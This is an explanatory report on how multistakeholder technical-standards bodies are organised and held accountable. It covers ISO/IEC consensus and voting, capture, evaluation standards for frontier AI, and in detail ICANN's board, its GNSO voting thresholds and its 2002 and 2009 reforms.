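# Multistakeholder bodies for technical standards: structure, membership and accountability

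## What a multistakeholder standards body is and what accountability means in one

A technical standard is a written, agreed way of doing something, such as shaping a plug, formatting a web page or testing a brake. The usual definition comes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). As reproduced by Croatia's national standards body, HZN, it says that a standard is a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Some standards describe products and interfaces, such as the USB-C connector. Others describe how an organisation should run itself, including how it should manage information security. People also call one firm's design a standard when it has won the market. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller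 and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software for AI computing. Questions about seats and votes do not arise for CUDA because nobody voted on it.

Private bodies write most standards. Mueller and Yoo, who favour this arrangement, argue that the people closest to a technology know best what will work, that a private body can revise its documents faster than a legislature can, and that its standards cross borders easily. Governments also save money. One stated aim of Circular A-119, from the US president's budget office, is to eliminate the government's cost of developing its own standards (OMB 2020).

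Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, goes further and argues that private standards have generally been better than those set by governments. He cites a 1986 study of broadcasting and a 2001 book on high-technology industries, which is fairly narrow support. Firms in such markets often need their products to work together, and a bad standard loses them sales. A safety test is a harder case, because the firm that takes the test may gain from an easier one. Mueller and Yoo concede that those with the deepest expertise often have interests that diverge from the public good. But they want critics to compare private standards with regulation as it exists, including its delays and gaps in expertise, rather than with an ideal that no institution reaches.

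A multistakeholder body is an organisation in which several kinds of interested party (companies, governments, users, experts) take part in decisions under agreed rules. Mueller and Yoo note that "multistakeholder" has no universally accepted definition. The definition they adopt requires two or more classes of actors to share authority over a matter of traditional public concern. A consortium made up only of companies does not meet this definition.

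### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

An annex to the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. A text can move from one category to the other without any change to its wording.

The plainest way for a standard to become binding is for an agency to name it in a regulation. Whoever must obey the regulation must then follow the standard. OMB's Circular A-119 directs US agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of standards the government writes for itself, in both regulation and purchasing, unless doing so would conflict with law or be impractical. An agency that prefers its own standard must report its reasons. Standards bodies often hold copyright in their documents, so people may have to pay to read a rule that binds them. OMB asks agencies to consider the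 price and whether the body offers free read-only access, but tells them not to reject a standard merely because one such factor is missing.

Buyers can do much the same without a law. If a government department or a large company buys only from suppliers that meet a standard, a supplier can still ignore the standard but will lose the sale. If a customer, lender or insurer writes the standard into its contract terms, failing to meet it is a legal breach, even if no statute mentions the standard. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes international examples from finance as models for AI. Countries that did not comply with the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering standards faced blacklisting in financial markets, and national regulators enforced the Basel III bank capital rules.

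People can ignore a voluntary standard they dislike. Once laws, buyers or contracts require them to follow it, their remaining protection is the standards body's accountability, which includes how the body writes its standards and who can correct it.

### Who belongs

Standards bodies define membership on four main bases, and some bodies mix them.

- Individuals: anyone may take part in their own name, as in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which works through open mailing lists and meetings and has no formal membership requirement.
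- Paying organisations: companies and other institutions join for a fee and vote as members, as in many industry consortia.
- National delegations: each country takes part through one national body, as in ISO and IEC.
- Constituencies with reserved seats: the rules recognise groups of participants with a shared interest and give each a share of the seats, as in ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers.

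None of these arrangements settles who has influence. An engineer who speaks as an individual may still work for a company with a stake in the result. Under national delegation, much of the bargaining happens within each country. In their directives for technical work, ISO/IEC (2026) expect each national body to take account of all the interests in its country before it votes. A consumer group that loses that domestic argument has no separate international vote. Fees keep some people out altogether, so OMB tells agencies to look at fee structures and modes of participation, with small firms and public interest groups in mind. Reserved seats address this problem directly, but someone has to decide which interests exist and how many seats each deserves.

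The American National Standards Institute's historical criteria for balance set numerical limits (ANSI, 2021). No single interest category may make up more than one-third of a group that handles safety standards, or a majority of any other group. On a safety committee of 24, one category could hold up to eight seats. The effect of these limits depends on how the body defines the categories. If it counted AI developers, chip makers and cloud providers as three separate interests, those three could fill all 24 seats without exceeding the limit. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, observes that criteria such as openness, balance and consensus have no generally accepted definition and that bodies apply them differently.

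### Consensus, votes and advice

Under a simple majority rule, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes, and the majority has no further obligation to the minority. A supermajority rule requires a larger fixed share of the votes, such as two-thirds. Consensus is less exact and need not be unanimous. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to take everyone's views into account.

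This definition gives the committee's chair a great deal of power. The committee's leaders decide what counts as a concerned interest, whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition, and whether consensus exists. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but ISO/IEC state that such opposition is not a veto. Objectors can appeal. If the leaders are in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the committee's participating members may be enough to move it forward.

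A committee drafts the standard by consensus, and national bodies then vote on it. The draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, including those from countries outside the committee, are against. If 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the 70 per cent in favour meets the two-thirds requirement. But if nobody else votes, the draft fails because 30 per cent of all votes are against. Ten more votes in favour from countries outside the committee would reduce the share against to 9 in 40, or 22.5 per cent, and the draft would pass.

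It would also pass if two of the nine objectors had attached no technical comments. ISO and IEC exclude such votes from the count, which would leave 21 votes in favour and 7 against, exactly one-quarter negative. A country that objects on ethical or political grounds must therefore state its objection in technical terms for its vote to count.

A right to advise is weaker than any of these. The advisory groups that serve the management boards of ISO and IEC can only make recommendations, and the boards choose the groups' members. The value of advice depends on what the decision-maker must do with it. Under the code of good practice annexed to the WTO's trade rules, a standards body that accepts the code must normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft. It must take the comments into account and, in some cases, reply to them on request, but it need not change the draft. Two terms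 for this division of labour come from ICANN. A supporting organisation develops policy on one subject and sends it to the board, while an advisory committee advises the board on behalf of governments, users or technical experts and does not make policy.

### Internal accountability, outside oversight and capture

Internal accountability is the power of a body's own participants to question or remove those who run it, or to reverse their decisions. Participants exercise it through elections, appeals and votes of no confidence, which vary in reach. OMB, for example, requires a voluntary consensus standards body to offer an appeals process, but only for procedural appeals. A participant can win such an appeal by showing that the committee withheld a draft or ignored an objection, but not merely by showing that the standard is poor.

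Outside oversight is the power of a non-participant, such as an agency, a court or an independent reviewer, to examine or reverse what the body does. A US antitrust dispute shows how it can work. NSS Labs, a firm that tested security software, sued AMTSO, a body that set standards for such tests and whose principal members included the software maker Symantec. As Contreras (2019) recounts, AMTSO invoked a 2004 law that shields standards organisations from "per se" antitrust liability, under which a court condemns an agreement without weighing its effects. To qualify, an organisation must have openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the claim, arguing that whether AMTSO met these requirements was a question of fact. In the United States, at least, a body's legal protection can therefore depend on its procedures.

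Neither form of control replaces the other. Participants understand the subject and can act early, but they have little reason to challenge a decision that suits all of them and harms people outside the body. An outside reviewer can take up those people's complaints, though usually later and with less technical knowledge.

Both serve partly as defences against capture, in which one interest reliably gets its way in a body meant to serve several. A pattern of results is better evidence of capture than a room full of industry engineers, who may disagree with one another or lose. Such a pattern can be hard to see in technical work. *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that standards are neither objective nor neutral, because their writers make normative choices under political and economic pressure. Yoo accepts that industry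 can capture a standards body and replies that government-led solutions are open to the same criticism. That is true, but a US agency usually answers to courts and a legislature, whereas a private body may be bound by little more than its own bylaws and general law.

Restructuring means changing who has seats, how votes are counted, who reviews the body or what legal form it takes. It can remedy capture by admitting an interest that the old rules left out, but it can also produce capture, since a group that keeps losing votes may find it easier to change who votes than to persuade the current voters.

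### What an evaluation standard for frontier AI would have to specify

An evaluation of frontier AI tests one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation standard sets out in writing how to run the test, who runs it, what access they have, and how they report the results. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and governments blur the two by describing evaluations in the language of standards. That language suggests expert deliberation and consensus, although the companies that build and sell AI also play a large part in designing the evaluations. Law has increased the demand for a proper standard. Yoo points to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and to a California law that requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. He expects later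 work to supply much of the substance.

Such a standard would have to name the capabilities that a tester looks for, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and the tasks that count as evidence of them. Choosing those tasks is difficult. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines about GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam and note that practising law is different from passing the exam. Similarly, the ability to answer a set of biology questions may be only loosely related to the ability to help someone make a weapon.

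The standard should also specify what access testers get. A tester with an ordinary customer account measures the model together with the company's filters. To find out what the model could do if those filters failed, the tester would need a version without them, and enough time and computing power to test it thoroughly. If the standard let the developer decide how much access to give, weak tests could produce reassuring results.

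Another element is the threshold, the result that triggers a required response, such as a further safeguard or a delayed release. Yoo argues that a standard should state an acceptable level of risk and compare it with what would happen without the technology, since zero risk is unattainable. His example is a model that is 99.999 per cent accurate, which still errs on average ten times in a million uses. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what happens when the model fails. Engineers can estimate the rate, but they have no special authority to decide how much harm other people should accept. This is the strongest reason for including representatives of other interests when the body sets the threshold.

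Yoo wants developers to disclose their testing methods to the firms that build on their models, partly so that those firms can judge whether a model was merely fitted to the test. He also warns that a full account of a model's defences could show attackers how to get around them. The standard would have to specify which findings go to the public, which go to a regulator, and which stay with those involved in the test.

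The tester's qualifications come last, and they include competence and independence. Standards practice already covers qualifications under conformity assessment, which is the checking of whether a product, system or organisation meets a standard. OMB counts the accreditation of those who do the checking as part of conformity assessment. For frontier AI, the relevant competence may lie outside computer science. Abdu and Jacobs warn that evaluations shift authority from specialists in fields such as privacy and civil rights to AI experts. A rule on independence would have to cover who pays the tester and whether the developer can choose a different one after a bad result.

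### Four questions for every case

The bodies in the following sections differ in subject, legal form and size. The same four questions apply to each of them:

1. Who has a seat?
2. How does a decision pass?
3. Who can change the structure?
4. Who outside can stop the body?

For ISO and IEC, national bodies hold the seats, and decisions pass by consensus and then by the double vote. On the third question, national bodies, committees and staff may all propose changes to the directives, but the two organisations' technical management boards approve them. The boards' latest project was a single set of procedures for both organisations, scheduled to take effect on 5 October 2026 (Rossi, 2026, *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*). On the fourth, no outside authority has to approve an ISO or IEC standard before publication. A government can keep a standard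 out of its country's law by declining to use it, but buyers and contracts can still require it.

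## ICANN: how its supporting organisations, advisory committees and constituencies fit together

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the root zone, the master list of domain endings such as .org and .uk. The domain name system (DNS) translates the name in a web address into the numeric address of a computer. This works worldwide only if all networks use the same list of endings and of who runs each one. ICANN also allocates numeric addresses at the highest level and keeps reference lists of the codes that internet protocols use.

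ICANN mostly makes policy, such as the rules for registering a name under .org, while other bodies, chiefly the IETF, write the protocols. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) state that it has no regulatory authority from any government, so its policies bind through contracts. For generic domain endings such as .com and .org, the registry that runs the ending and the registrars that sell names under it sign agreements with ICANN that oblige them to follow its "consensus policies".

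### Community, board and staff

*About Us*, a guide for individual internet users from ICANN At-Large, divides ICANN into community, board and staff. The community develops policy and gives advice, the board accepts or rejects the policy, and the staff support the community and carry out what the board approves.

There are three supporting organisations:

- The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) covers generic endings.
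- The Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) covers the endings of countries and territories, such as .uk. Any organisation that manages one may join.
- The Address Supporting Organization (ASO) covers numeric addresses. Only the regional internet registries, which distribute addresses in their parts of the world, can be members.

Country-code managers have more freedom than generic registries. A ccNSO policy binds managers only while they are members, and they can resign. A member can also be exempted from a policy by declaring that following it would breach local custom, religion or public policy, and that not following it would not harm the DNS. The ccNSO's council can disagree with the declaration, but only by consensus, which a vote of 14 of its 18 members may demonstrate.

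The four advisory committees have no legal authority to act for ICANN. The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) is open to all national governments. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) speaks for individual internet users. Its 15 members include two from each of five regional user organisations, and ICANN's Nominating Committee picks the other five. The Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) advises on the safety of the naming and addressing systems, and the Root Server System Advisory Committee (RSSAC) advises on the servers that publish the root zone. The board appoints the members of SSAC and RSSAC, much as the management boards of ISO and IEC choose their own advisers.

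### Who fills the board

The board has 16 voting directors.

| Who chooses | Voting directors |
|---|---|
| Nominating Committee | 8 |
| GNSO | 2 |
| ccNSO | 2 |
| ASO | 2 |
| At-Large community | 1 |
| The president of ICANN, by virtue of the office | 1 |

ICANN's bylaws provide for four liaisons who attend Board meetings and speak but have no vote. The GAC, the SSAC and the RSSAC each send one. ICANN At-Large lists five liaisons, including one from the IETF and one from a Technical Liaison Group of other standards bodies.

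No government official may be a director, so governments can take part in board discussions but cannot vote. Individual users also have only an advisory committee, but they fill one voting seat. Directors must act in what they reasonably believe to be ICANN's best interests, and may not act as representatives of the group that nominated them. Each of five world regions must have at least one director and no more than five, not counting the president.

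The Nominating Committee, which fills half the board, has 18 voting delegates. The GNSO sends seven and the ALAC five, while the ASO, the ccNSO, the GAC, the SSAC, the RSSAC and the IETF send one each. The bylaws are inconsistent about the GAC's delegate, who has a vote under the clause on the Nominating Committee but is a non-voting liaison under the clause on the GAC. The board appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote.

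The case for ICANN's Nominating Committee is that it chooses half the directors, who therefore do not owe their seats to any one interest. Its delegates are supposed to be neutral, and no member can take a seat the committee fills until their service on it has ended. But the delegates come from the same groups that fill the other seats, and the shares are uneven. Of the GNSO's seven delegates, one comes from the registries, one from the registrars, four from commercial users of the internet, and one from consumer and civil society groups. Commercial and non-commercial users have equal numbers on the GNSO's own council, however.

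### Inside the GNSO

The GNSO is the most elaborate part of ICANN because its policies impose duties on companies that have opposing interests. It has four stakeholder groups, divided between two houses. The contracted parties house contains the registries and registrars, which have agreements with ICANN. The non-contracted parties house contains everyone else, in a commercial and a non-commercial group. The current allocation of seats on the GNSO's council dates from a reorganisation that ICANN (2009) wrote into its bylaws.

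| House | Who holds the votes | Votes on the council |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted parties (7) | Registries | 3 |
| | Registrars | 3 |
| | Nominating Committee appointee | 1 |
| Non-contracted parties (13) | Commercial group | 6 |
| | Non-commercial group | 6 |
| | Nominating Committee appointee | 1 |

The Nominating Committee also appoints a third councillor, who belongs to neither house and cannot vote but may propose motions and chair the council. The bylaws allow no more than one officer, director or employee of any organisation to serve on the council at a time.

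Constituencies belong to the stakeholder groups. The commercial group has three, one each for business users, intellectual property owners, and internet service and connectivity providers. The non-commercial group includes the Noncommercial Users Constituency (NCUC), which represents individuals as well as organisations (*Bylaws of the Noncommercial Users Constituency*, 2018).

An ordinary motion needs a majority in each house, so the two houses have equal weight, although the companies under contract have six councillors and the users and other businesses have twelve. A councillor from a registry casts one-seventh of the vote in one house, while a councillor from a consumer group casts one-thirteenth in the other. One defence of this arrangement is that the companies under contract must carry out the policies and know what they cost. The objection is that it gives companies a large say in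 whether the rules they are subject to pass.

Each house also nominates one of the GNSO's two directors, which requires the support of 60 per cent of its members. In the non-contracted house that means 8 votes out of 13. Neither the commercial nor the non-commercial group can reach 8 even with the Nominating Committee's appointee, so either group's candidate needs the support of at least one councillor from the other group.

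### One policy from issue report to board vote

Suppose that the non-commercial group wants registrars to warn customers earlier before a domain name expires. GNSO (2026) translates the bylaws' fractions into numbers of votes in its operating procedures, and the main ones are these:

| Step | Rule | Contracted votes (of 7) | Non-contracted votes (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request an issue report | More than a quarter of each house, or a majority of one | 2 and 4, or 4 alone | or 7 alone |
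| Start the policy process, if in scope | More than a third of each house, or more than two-thirds of one | 3 and 5, or 5 alone | or 9 alone |
| Approve the working group's charter, if in scope | Same as for starting the process | 3 and 5, or 5 alone | or 9 alone |
| Approve the recommendations | Majority of each house, with support from three of the four stakeholder groups | 4 | 7 |
| Approve by supermajority | Two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other | 5, 6 or 4 | with 9, 7 or 10 respectively |

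The process begins with an issue report, which sets out the problem and who raised it. To request one, the non-commercial group needs its own six votes plus either one more from its own house or two from the contracted house. The board or any advisory committee can also request a report without a council vote. The ALAC, for instance, could do so on behalf of individual users.

ICANN's staff then have 45 days to prepare a preliminary report, unless they ask for more time. The report includes the opinion of ICANN's general counsel on whether the subject falls within ICANN's mission and the GNSO's role. After public comments, the staff produce a final version. The counsel's opinion affects how many votes are needed to start work. A subject within the GNSO's scope needs 9 votes in the non-contracted house or 5 in the contracted house, while one outside it needs a supermajority. If the board requested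 the report, the council must start the process without a vote.

The council next approves a charter that defines the task, and a working group usually does the drafting. Any participant in a GNSO stakeholder group or constituency should be able to join the working group as an individual. The working group publishes an initial report for public comment and then sends a final report to the council. Before the final report, the council can end the process only for significant cause and by a supermajority. Because the first steps are easy and stopping the process is hard, a minority can at least get its problem examined.

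Approval is harder. Many recommendations can pass with a simple majority of each house, provided that at least three of the four stakeholder groups each have a councillor who votes in favour. For example, if the registries and the commercial group all vote against a proposal and everyone else votes for it, it wins majorities of 4 votes in one house and 7 in the other, but fails because only two stakeholder groups support it.

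The rule on expiry notices would impose a new duty on registrars. If ICANN's contracts specify a two-thirds vote of the council as proof of consensus for such a duty, the council must approve the rule by a supermajority.

### How to reach a supermajority, and how to block one

Three combinations are enough: 5 contracted votes with 9 non-contracted votes, 6 with 7, or 4 with 10. The thresholds are based on all members of a house, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against unless someone else casts that member's vote. A draft of the GNSO's voting rules explicitly fixed the denominator at the number of seats (GNSO, 2010).

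Suppose all three registrars vote against the expiry rule. The registries and the Nominating Committee's appointee can still cast 4 votes for it in the contracted house, and the rule then passes if 10 of the 13 non-contracted councillors support it. To block it, the registrars need either one more vote against it in their own house, which would leave only 3 in favour, or 4 votes against it in the other house, which would leave 9 in favour, one short of the 10 required.

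The commercial group also needs allies to block a proposal. If its six councillors vote against, the proposal still passes if the other seven non-contracted councillors and at least six contracted councillors vote in favour. To block it, the group needs either one more non-contracted vote or two contracted votes against. The same is true of the non-commercial group.

A stakeholder group therefore cannot block a supermajority alone, but it can if the Nominating Committee's appointee in its house sides with it, because all three combinations require a majority in both houses. When the two groups in a house disagree, the appointee, whom the committee picked for supposed neutrality, has the deciding vote in that house.

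Registries and registrars, the companies under contract, can together block any new duty that requires a supermajority, even if all 13 non-contracted councillors want it. Every supermajority includes at least 4 contracted votes, and the Nominating Committee's appointee can supply only one of them, so at least three must come from registries or registrars. Either group can be outvoted if it opposes the duty alone.

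The commercial constituencies have also objected to the house structure. In 2016, when the GNSO was deciding how to use the new powers the community was about to receive, the drafting team's members from all three commercial constituencies opposed having the council exercise them under its existing voting structure (GNSO, 2016). Despite their opposition, the bylaws now make a majority of each house the default for those powers too. The commercial group has 6 of the 13 votes in its house, so it needs at least one more for a majority there.

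### What the board must do to say no

According to ICANN's overview of its community, the board has "the ultimate authority to approve or reject policy recommendations". If the council passed a recommendation by a supermajority, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the board finds that the policy is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community. With all 16 directors present, rejection takes 11 votes. If the council approved the recommendation by less than a supermajority, a majority of the board can reject it.

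If the board rejects a recommendation, it must send the council a statement of its reasons, and the two then discuss it. The council affirms or modifies the recommendation and sends it back. If the resubmitted recommendation wins a supermajority on the council, the board again needs a vote of more than two-thirds to reject it.

Governments have a similar protection for their advice. The board must take any GAC advice on public policy into account and give reasons if it acts against that advice. When the GAC gives consensus advice, which it adopts by general agreement with no formal objection, the board can reject it only with at least 60 per cent of the vote, or 10 of 16 directors. The board and the GAC must then try in good faith to find a mutually acceptable solution. If they fail, the board can still reject the advice, but it must explain why in writing.

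On a full board, the 60 per cent rule requires only one vote more than a bare majority of nine. If nine directors want to reject consensus advice and seven do not, the board may not act against it. The governments then prevail over a majority of the directors, although no government official is a director. Their right to advise is therefore partly a right to decide. The duty to negotiate gives their advice more influence, because delay can be costly to a company waiting for a decision.

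A single government can weaken this right by formally objecting, because the advice then loses its consensus status. The board must still consider the advice and give the GAC its reasons, but it can reject the advice without a special majority. The other advisory committees are always in a similar position. The board must tell them what it did with their formal advice and why, but it can reject the advice by an ordinary vote.

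If the GNSO council has recommended a policy by supermajority and the GAC has advised against it by consensus, a full board needs 10 votes to reject the advice and 11 to reject the policy. A board split nine to seven can do neither, so it has a strong reason to seek a compromise. If the council approved the policy by less than a supermajority, nine directors can reject it, which puts the governments in a much better position.

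### Who may join, and whom the groups answer to

Each GNSO stakeholder group and constituency admits its own members, under criteria that ICANN approves. The common rules in the GNSO's operating procedures call for published and objective criteria. Existing members may object to an applicant only on the basis of those criteria, and the applicant may reply. Someone who believes a rejection was unfair can complain to ICANN's ombudsman or to a neutral third party whom both sides accept. To keep fees from shutting people out, the groups should charge according to ability to pay or offer hardship relief. Nobody should be a voting member of more than one group.

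Governments appoint their own officials to the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) certifies the local organisations through which internet users take part, and some regional bodies also admit users directly.

People who do not fit any existing constituency can petition the board for a new one, but only in the non-contracted house. They must explain how it would improve the GNSO's policy work and why it represents its stakeholders worldwide, and propose a stakeholder group for it to join. The board posts the petition for public comment. If recognised, the new constituency gets no council seats of its own, because seats belong to stakeholder groups. A new commercial constituency would have to seek a share of the six seats already divided among the three existing commercial constituencies.

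These arrangements leave open how a constituency's leaders answer to its members, and how its members answer to the people they claim to represent. The post-2016 bylaws gave a community working group a second set of tasks, known as Work Stream 2, which included improving the accountability of supporting organisations and advisory committees, including processes "helpful to prevent capture". In its 2018 recommendations, the working group asked these bodies to write down how they take decisions, how a member can challenge an election or a formal decision, and how an applicant can contest a refusal of membership. It also asked them to publish a short report each year on what they had done to improve.

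These requests were modest, and the GNSO's rules had covered some of them since 2010. The working group presented them as good practices that each body could adopt where they suited it. Six of the seven supporting organisations and advisory committees it examined had chartered the group. Its recommendations strengthened internal accountability but added no outside oversight.

### Who can change the seats

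Only the board can propose an amendment to ICANN's bylaws. To change the number of directors or who nominates them, it needs the votes of three-quarters of all directors (12 of 16) and the approval of the Empowered Community, the legal entity through which five of ICANN's groups act together. ICANN used this procedure in 2026, when the Empowered Community Administration (2026) certified approval of changes to two other protected articles.

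A change to the board's seats needs the Empowered Community's approval. The GNSO's houses and voting thresholds and the 60 per cent rule for government advice have weaker protection. The board can change these with a vote of two-thirds of all directors (11 of 16) after public comment, and the change takes effect unless the community rejects it.

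## ICANN's reforms of 2002 and 2009: ending public elections and regrouping the constituencies

ICANN has twice reorganised its seats on a large scale. In 2002 it ended public elections to its board, and in 2009 it regrouped the constituencies that make policy for generic domain names. Critics of both reforms accused ICANN of taking power from outsiders and giving it to the companies, directors and staff who already ran it. The evidence largely supports that charge for 2002 but mostly contradicts it for 2009.

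### The online election of 2000

The US Commerce Department planned ICANN in 1998 and then oversaw it by contract. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*, the plan gave nine of the 19 board seats to supporting organisations, nine to individual internet users and one to the president. Appointees filled the user seats at first. In 1999 the board leaned towards letting users elect a council that would choose the directors. Campaign groups objected at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, and the board agreed to direct elections for five of the nine user seats, one in each region of the world.

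Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could register for free. ICANN mailed each applicant a personal number, which the applicant had to enter on its website to become a voting member. It expected about 20,000 applicants, but about 158,000 registered. A late surge, mainly from Asia, overwhelmed the server, and an unknown number of people gave up. Only 76,183 of those who registered activated their membership. Some of the rest had presumably lost interest, while others never received the letter, which ICANN addressed in Latin characters in every country.

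A nominating committee put forward some candidates, and members could add others by endorsing them. In October, 34,035 people voted. The table combines the membership figures in ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) with the Carter Center's count of votes.

| Region | Activated members | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 315 | 130 | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia-Pacific | 38,246 | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh |
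| Europe | 23,442 | 11,309 | Andy Mueller-Maguhn |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,548 | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos |
| North America | 10,632 | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach |

Some of the winners came from the industry. According to HPCwire (2000), Katoh worked for Fujitsu, and Quaynor and Moura Campos also came from technology companies, while Mueller-Maguhn was a self-employed journalist and consultant. The election still let critics of the sitting board run against it, as some member-nominated candidates did in Europe and North America.

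One complaint was low turnout. CBS News (2000) reported that fewer than a third of North American members voted. The worldwide total was a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who could have registered. Because seats were assigned by region, one vote in Africa also carried about 136 times the weight of one in Asia-Pacific. HPCwire reports that ICANN refused, on privacy grounds, to give candidates the names of voters, which made it hard to campaign.

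People worried more about voting in national blocs. In Europe, heavy press coverage brought out German voters. In Asia, a Japanese campaign group later reported that a company and government agencies had solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. The Carter Center said this appeared to have happened, though its observers had not seen it. It also warned that one person with several email addresses could register several times, and said that people in Asia had apparently registered others in batches. The Center did not show that fraud had decided any seat.

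The Carter Center's observer called voter registration "seriously flawed" but judged it an adequate basis for the vote. He had sat on the committee that designed the election, so his verdict was not fully independent. He recommended larger servers, more languages and an outside contractor to maintain the voters' list. He left open whether elections were the best way to represent users.

### Lynn's case against elections

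M. Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president since March 2001, argued in the *President's Report* of February 2002 that the organisation was failing. Most managers of country-code domains and most operators of the root servers had signed no agreement with it. Lynn thought ICANN needed three to five times its budget and spent far too much time on process. He considered the dispute over user elections the largest single distraction.

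Lynn called such elections "fatally flawed". The world has no electoral roll and no consistent way to verify identity, so the voters would always be a small, self-selected group. An organised interest could recruit enough voters to win. He thought governments had a better claim to speak for the public than a few thousand scattered volunteers.

The figures from 2000 give some support to the point about capture. In Africa, 66 votes were enough for a majority, and one medium-sized employer could have supplied them. Larger electorates are harder to capture, but the reports from Japan suggest that companies and governments were willing to try.

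Lynn's proposed replacement was also open to capture, because directors would have had great control over who succeeded them. He wanted a board of 15. Governments would nominate five members, who could not be policymaking officials, and a Nominating Committee would nominate another five. The remaining five would be the president and the heads of four policy and technical bodies. The sitting board would have to confirm all ten nominees. It would also supply three of the Nominating Committee's seven voting members and appoint the other four. Lynn also expected that the independent review panel, which ICANN was then setting up, would waste time. He instead proposed an ombudsman who could only make recommendations.

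Public-interest groups protested. The Center for Effective Government's *No ICANN Fix It* lists disregard for direct participation by the online public among their complaints. According to a press article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, several members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to get involved. The department had some leverage because its agreement with ICANN was due for review that autumn.

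On 20 June, a committee of ICANN's board issued a blueprint that dropped or glossed over the plan's more controversial proposals, according to Mondaq's *ICANN Issues Blueprint for Reform for Beleaguered Organization*. The blueprint also recommended limiting ICANN's policymaking to matters reasonably related to its technical mission. More than 500 people attended an open session in Bucharest on the eve of the board's vote (Wagner 2002, *Board Takes Feedback on ICANN Reform*). The board approved the blueprint, and new bylaws took effect in December 2002.

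### What users received in exchange

The new bylaws contained no publicly elected seats. They created the Nominating Committee but drew most of its delegates from ICANN's groups, an improvement on Lynn's version. Governments did not get their five nominations and remained advisers.

Individual users got the ALAC, which could send the board a liaison but not a voting director. They went from five votes on a board of 19 to none, and lost their claim to the four user seats that ICANN had never opened to election. Until 2010, when they got the single voting seat they have now, their only say in choosing directors was through the ALAC's delegates on the Nominating Committee.

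The bylaws also divided the Domain Name Supporting Organization. Its country-code managers, whose cooperation Lynn badly wanted, left to form their own body, the ccNSO, and its six other constituencies became the GNSO.

In September 2002 the Commerce Department, the only outside party with real power over ICANN, renewed its agreement with ICANN for a year. It asked for regular progress reports but did not require ICANN to restore elections as a condition.

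The 2002 reform is hard to describe as anything but a loss for outsiders. ICANN's president proposed it, the board approved it, and the people who lost their votes could not stop it. Its defenders can fairly say that 34,035 voters did not represent the world's internet users, but ICANN abolished the elections without trying the repairs that the Carter Center had proposed for most of the faults in registration.

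### The London School of Economics review

ICANN next commissioned the London School of Economics (LSE) to review the GNSO. *A Review of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO)* (Bastow, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2006) found that the GNSO's six constituencies reflected the interests present at the start of the decade and adapted poorly to new ones. Registries and registrars participated actively, but participation was narrow in the groups for business users, intellectual property owners, internet service providers and noncommercial users. A small core dominated some constituencies. Newcomers had to join a constituency before they could take part, yet the constituencies were almost invisible outside ICANN.

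The reviewers also criticised the voting. Each constituency had three councillors, but those from the registries and registrars cast two votes each. That gave the two groups 12 votes, as many as the other four constituencies combined. Three appointees of the Nominating Committee brought the total to 27.

Bastow and colleagues recommended three larger constituencies, for registration companies, business users and civil society, on a council of 16. They wanted to abolish weighted votes and raise the threshold for consensus from 66 to 75 per cent. Companies and people would join ICANN directly and then choose a constituency.

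The Internet Governance Project's *LSE report released another ICANN reform* (2006) objected that the plan only redistributed the weighting, giving some sectors five votes and another three. With a 75 per cent threshold, a proposal would need 12 of 16 votes, so a sector with five could block it alone but a sector with three could not. The project, which belonged to the noncommercial constituency, accepted some protection for companies that depend on ICANN's contracts. It saw no reason to give business users a veto and deny one to civil society, and the LSE team's summary does not explain the difference.

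Constituencies judged the plan largely by what they stood to lose. Comments posted to the registrars' mailing list, in ICANN's *LSE Review comments* (2007), showed low support for ending weighted voting. ICANN's *GNSO Improvements Annexes* record that the business constituency, which had no double votes, supported the change.

### How the council came to have two houses

In February 2008, a committee of the board proposed a different arrangement. According to ICANN's *GNSO Improvements Report Summary* (2008), the committee wanted four stakeholder groups with four seats each, three Nominating Committee appointees, and no weighted votes. *ICANN Policy Issue*, by the civil-society group IP Justice, welcomed the plan as a much fairer allocation of votes.

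The board accepted the rest of the committee's package in June but gave the GNSO 30 days to agree on the council's structure. A nine-person working group proposed the two houses, which let registries and registrars keep equal weight with everyone else without double votes. The board endorsed the design on 28 August by 13 votes to 0 (ICANN, 2008). Bruce Tonkin, a director who worked for a registrar, stayed out of the discussion of seat numbers, but the board's minutes record no abstentions in the final vote.

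| Group | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|
| Registries | 6 | 3 of 7 in the contracted house |
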